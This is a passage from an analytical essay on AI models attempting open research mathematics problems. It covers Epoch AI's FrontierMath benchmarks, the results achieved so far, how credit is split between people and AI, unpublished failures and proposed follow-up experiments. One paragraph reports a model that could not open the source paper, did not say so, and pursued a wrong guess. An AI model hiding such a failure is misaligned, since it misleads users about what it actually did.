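Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* is a more direct test. It began with 14 research problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, each with a program that checks proposed answers. The people who contributed the problems guessed how long the best-placed mathematician, working full time, would need for a 50 per cent chance of success. The shortest guess was one to four weeks, and the longest was three to ten years. The contributors stressed that these guesses were quite possibly "no better than noise".

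The benchmark had grown to 50 problems by the end of July. Some may be impossible, so an AI that fails to solve a problem is not necessarily at fault. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath: Open Problems* estimates that at least 10 per cent of the problems, and probably fewer than 40 per cent, have no answer the program could accept. That is between 5 and 20 of the 50.

These are the clearest successes so far:

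- **Hypergraphs.** GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that Will Brian and Paul Larson had posed in 2019, as Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports. Three other models later solved it in Epoch AI's own harness. *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* gives the estimate of one to three months and says that five to ten mathematicians had made serious attempts.
- **The Mathieu group M₂₃.** Huang and colleagues found the long-sought polynomial whose roots have this group as their symmetries. The benchmark rates the problem a major advance. One of the team said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and the AI contributions.
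- **The Hadamard matrix of order 668.** This is a 668 × 668 table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Alpöge, two colleagues and Claude found one in August, along with others that fill every gap up to order 2,000. Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, quotes Alpöge's description of the work as "weekend fun".

The first problem solved had one of the shorter estimates, but a major advance followed within months. A handful of successes can't show whether the estimates predict anything, especially when the amount of human help varied so much. A proper test would give every problem the same budget and compare the estimates for solved and unsolved problems. Epoch AI's standard trials come close, with four attempts per problem and up to a million tokens of output for each. But the Grothendieck run used 152 million tokens, so failure in these trials wouldn't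 show what a long project could achieve.

Epoch AI has also changed how it divides credit between people and AI. It first recorded the M₂₃ result as a human solution because it wasn't clear that AI had contributed the core ideas. It provisionally marked the Hadamard matrix as solved by AI. In September it added a "human + AI" label for problems that people probably wouldn't have solved without AI but that AI didn't solve alone, and it relabelled several problems. This is fairer to the collaborators, but the total number of "AI solutions" now depends on how a reader counts the mixed cases.

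### Failures that nobody publishes

A company that announces ten solved problems doesn't have to list the ones its model failed to solve. A curated set of problems helps by providing a total to compare the successes with, which Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath: Open Problems* (2026) calls a "denominator".

Even this record has gaps. Epoch AI stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website in June. In July it removed the hypergraph problem, which had already been solved, because in hindsight the problem was not notable enough. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but they make it harder to work out later what models could and couldn't do.

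*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses a stricter design. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August for their interest and difficulty. Five AI systems then tried to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without help and with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent). If it used the whole budget of $20,400, each solution cost about $10,200. AlphaProof Nexus's much lower figure excludes failures.

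Accounts of individual failures are rarer than scores, but they can be more informative. *More on AI and math* reports a test in which GPT-5.5 Pro solved neither of two open problems. On the first, it could not open the paper that stated the problem. It didn't mention this, and spent a long time working on its own guess at the question, which was wrong. Such a mistake could ruin a run of any length, but it would never appear in a list of solved problems.

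Selective publication also distorts the evidence on the four explanations, because the best-documented breakdowns come from projects that recovered well enough to produce a paper. Li and colleagues know about the lost warning because a later test exposed the false record. Losses that nobody notices go unreported, and a run that drifted for a month and produced nothing is unlikely to get a case study. Weaknesses that people could repair are therefore probably overrepresented.

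### Experiments that would separate the causes

The most useful experiment would restart a documented run several times from the same point, changing one thing at a time. Session 17 of the Grothendieck run, just before the operators stepped in, would be a good starting point. Some copies would continue unchanged, and others would use a newer model with the same notes. A third group would be told every five sessions to look for a common cause of recent failures.

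If the newer model stopped trying variations without being told to, the older one was probably too weak. If only the copies with regular instructions stopped, the models had the ability but failed to recognise when to use it, as Li and colleagues believe. And if the unchanged copies often changed course within a few sessions, the operators' intervention mattered less than it seemed.

Researchers could start a second set of copies from session 43, before the false record, and restore the lost warning in half of them. Comparing the two halves would show whether the missing warning caused the error. To study verifiers, researchers could plant a few false lemmas among the accepted results, then count how many later results depended on them before an agent noticed.

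These experiments would not be especially expensive. The reasoning model cost about $5,400 for 240 sessions, or $22.50 per session. Running twenty copies of five sessions each would cost about $2,250 for each version of the experiment, plus the coding agents. The hypothesis about training data is harder to test directly, because it would require training a model on project logs, and few complete logs exist.

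Part of that hypothesis can be tested without a new run. If a project keeps every version of its summary, researchers can measure how long headline numbers last compared with the caveats attached to them. Random forgetting would remove both at similar rates, while a drift towards the style of finished papers would remove the caveats first. The roughly 200 versions from the Grothendieck run would suit this test, if the archive still has them.
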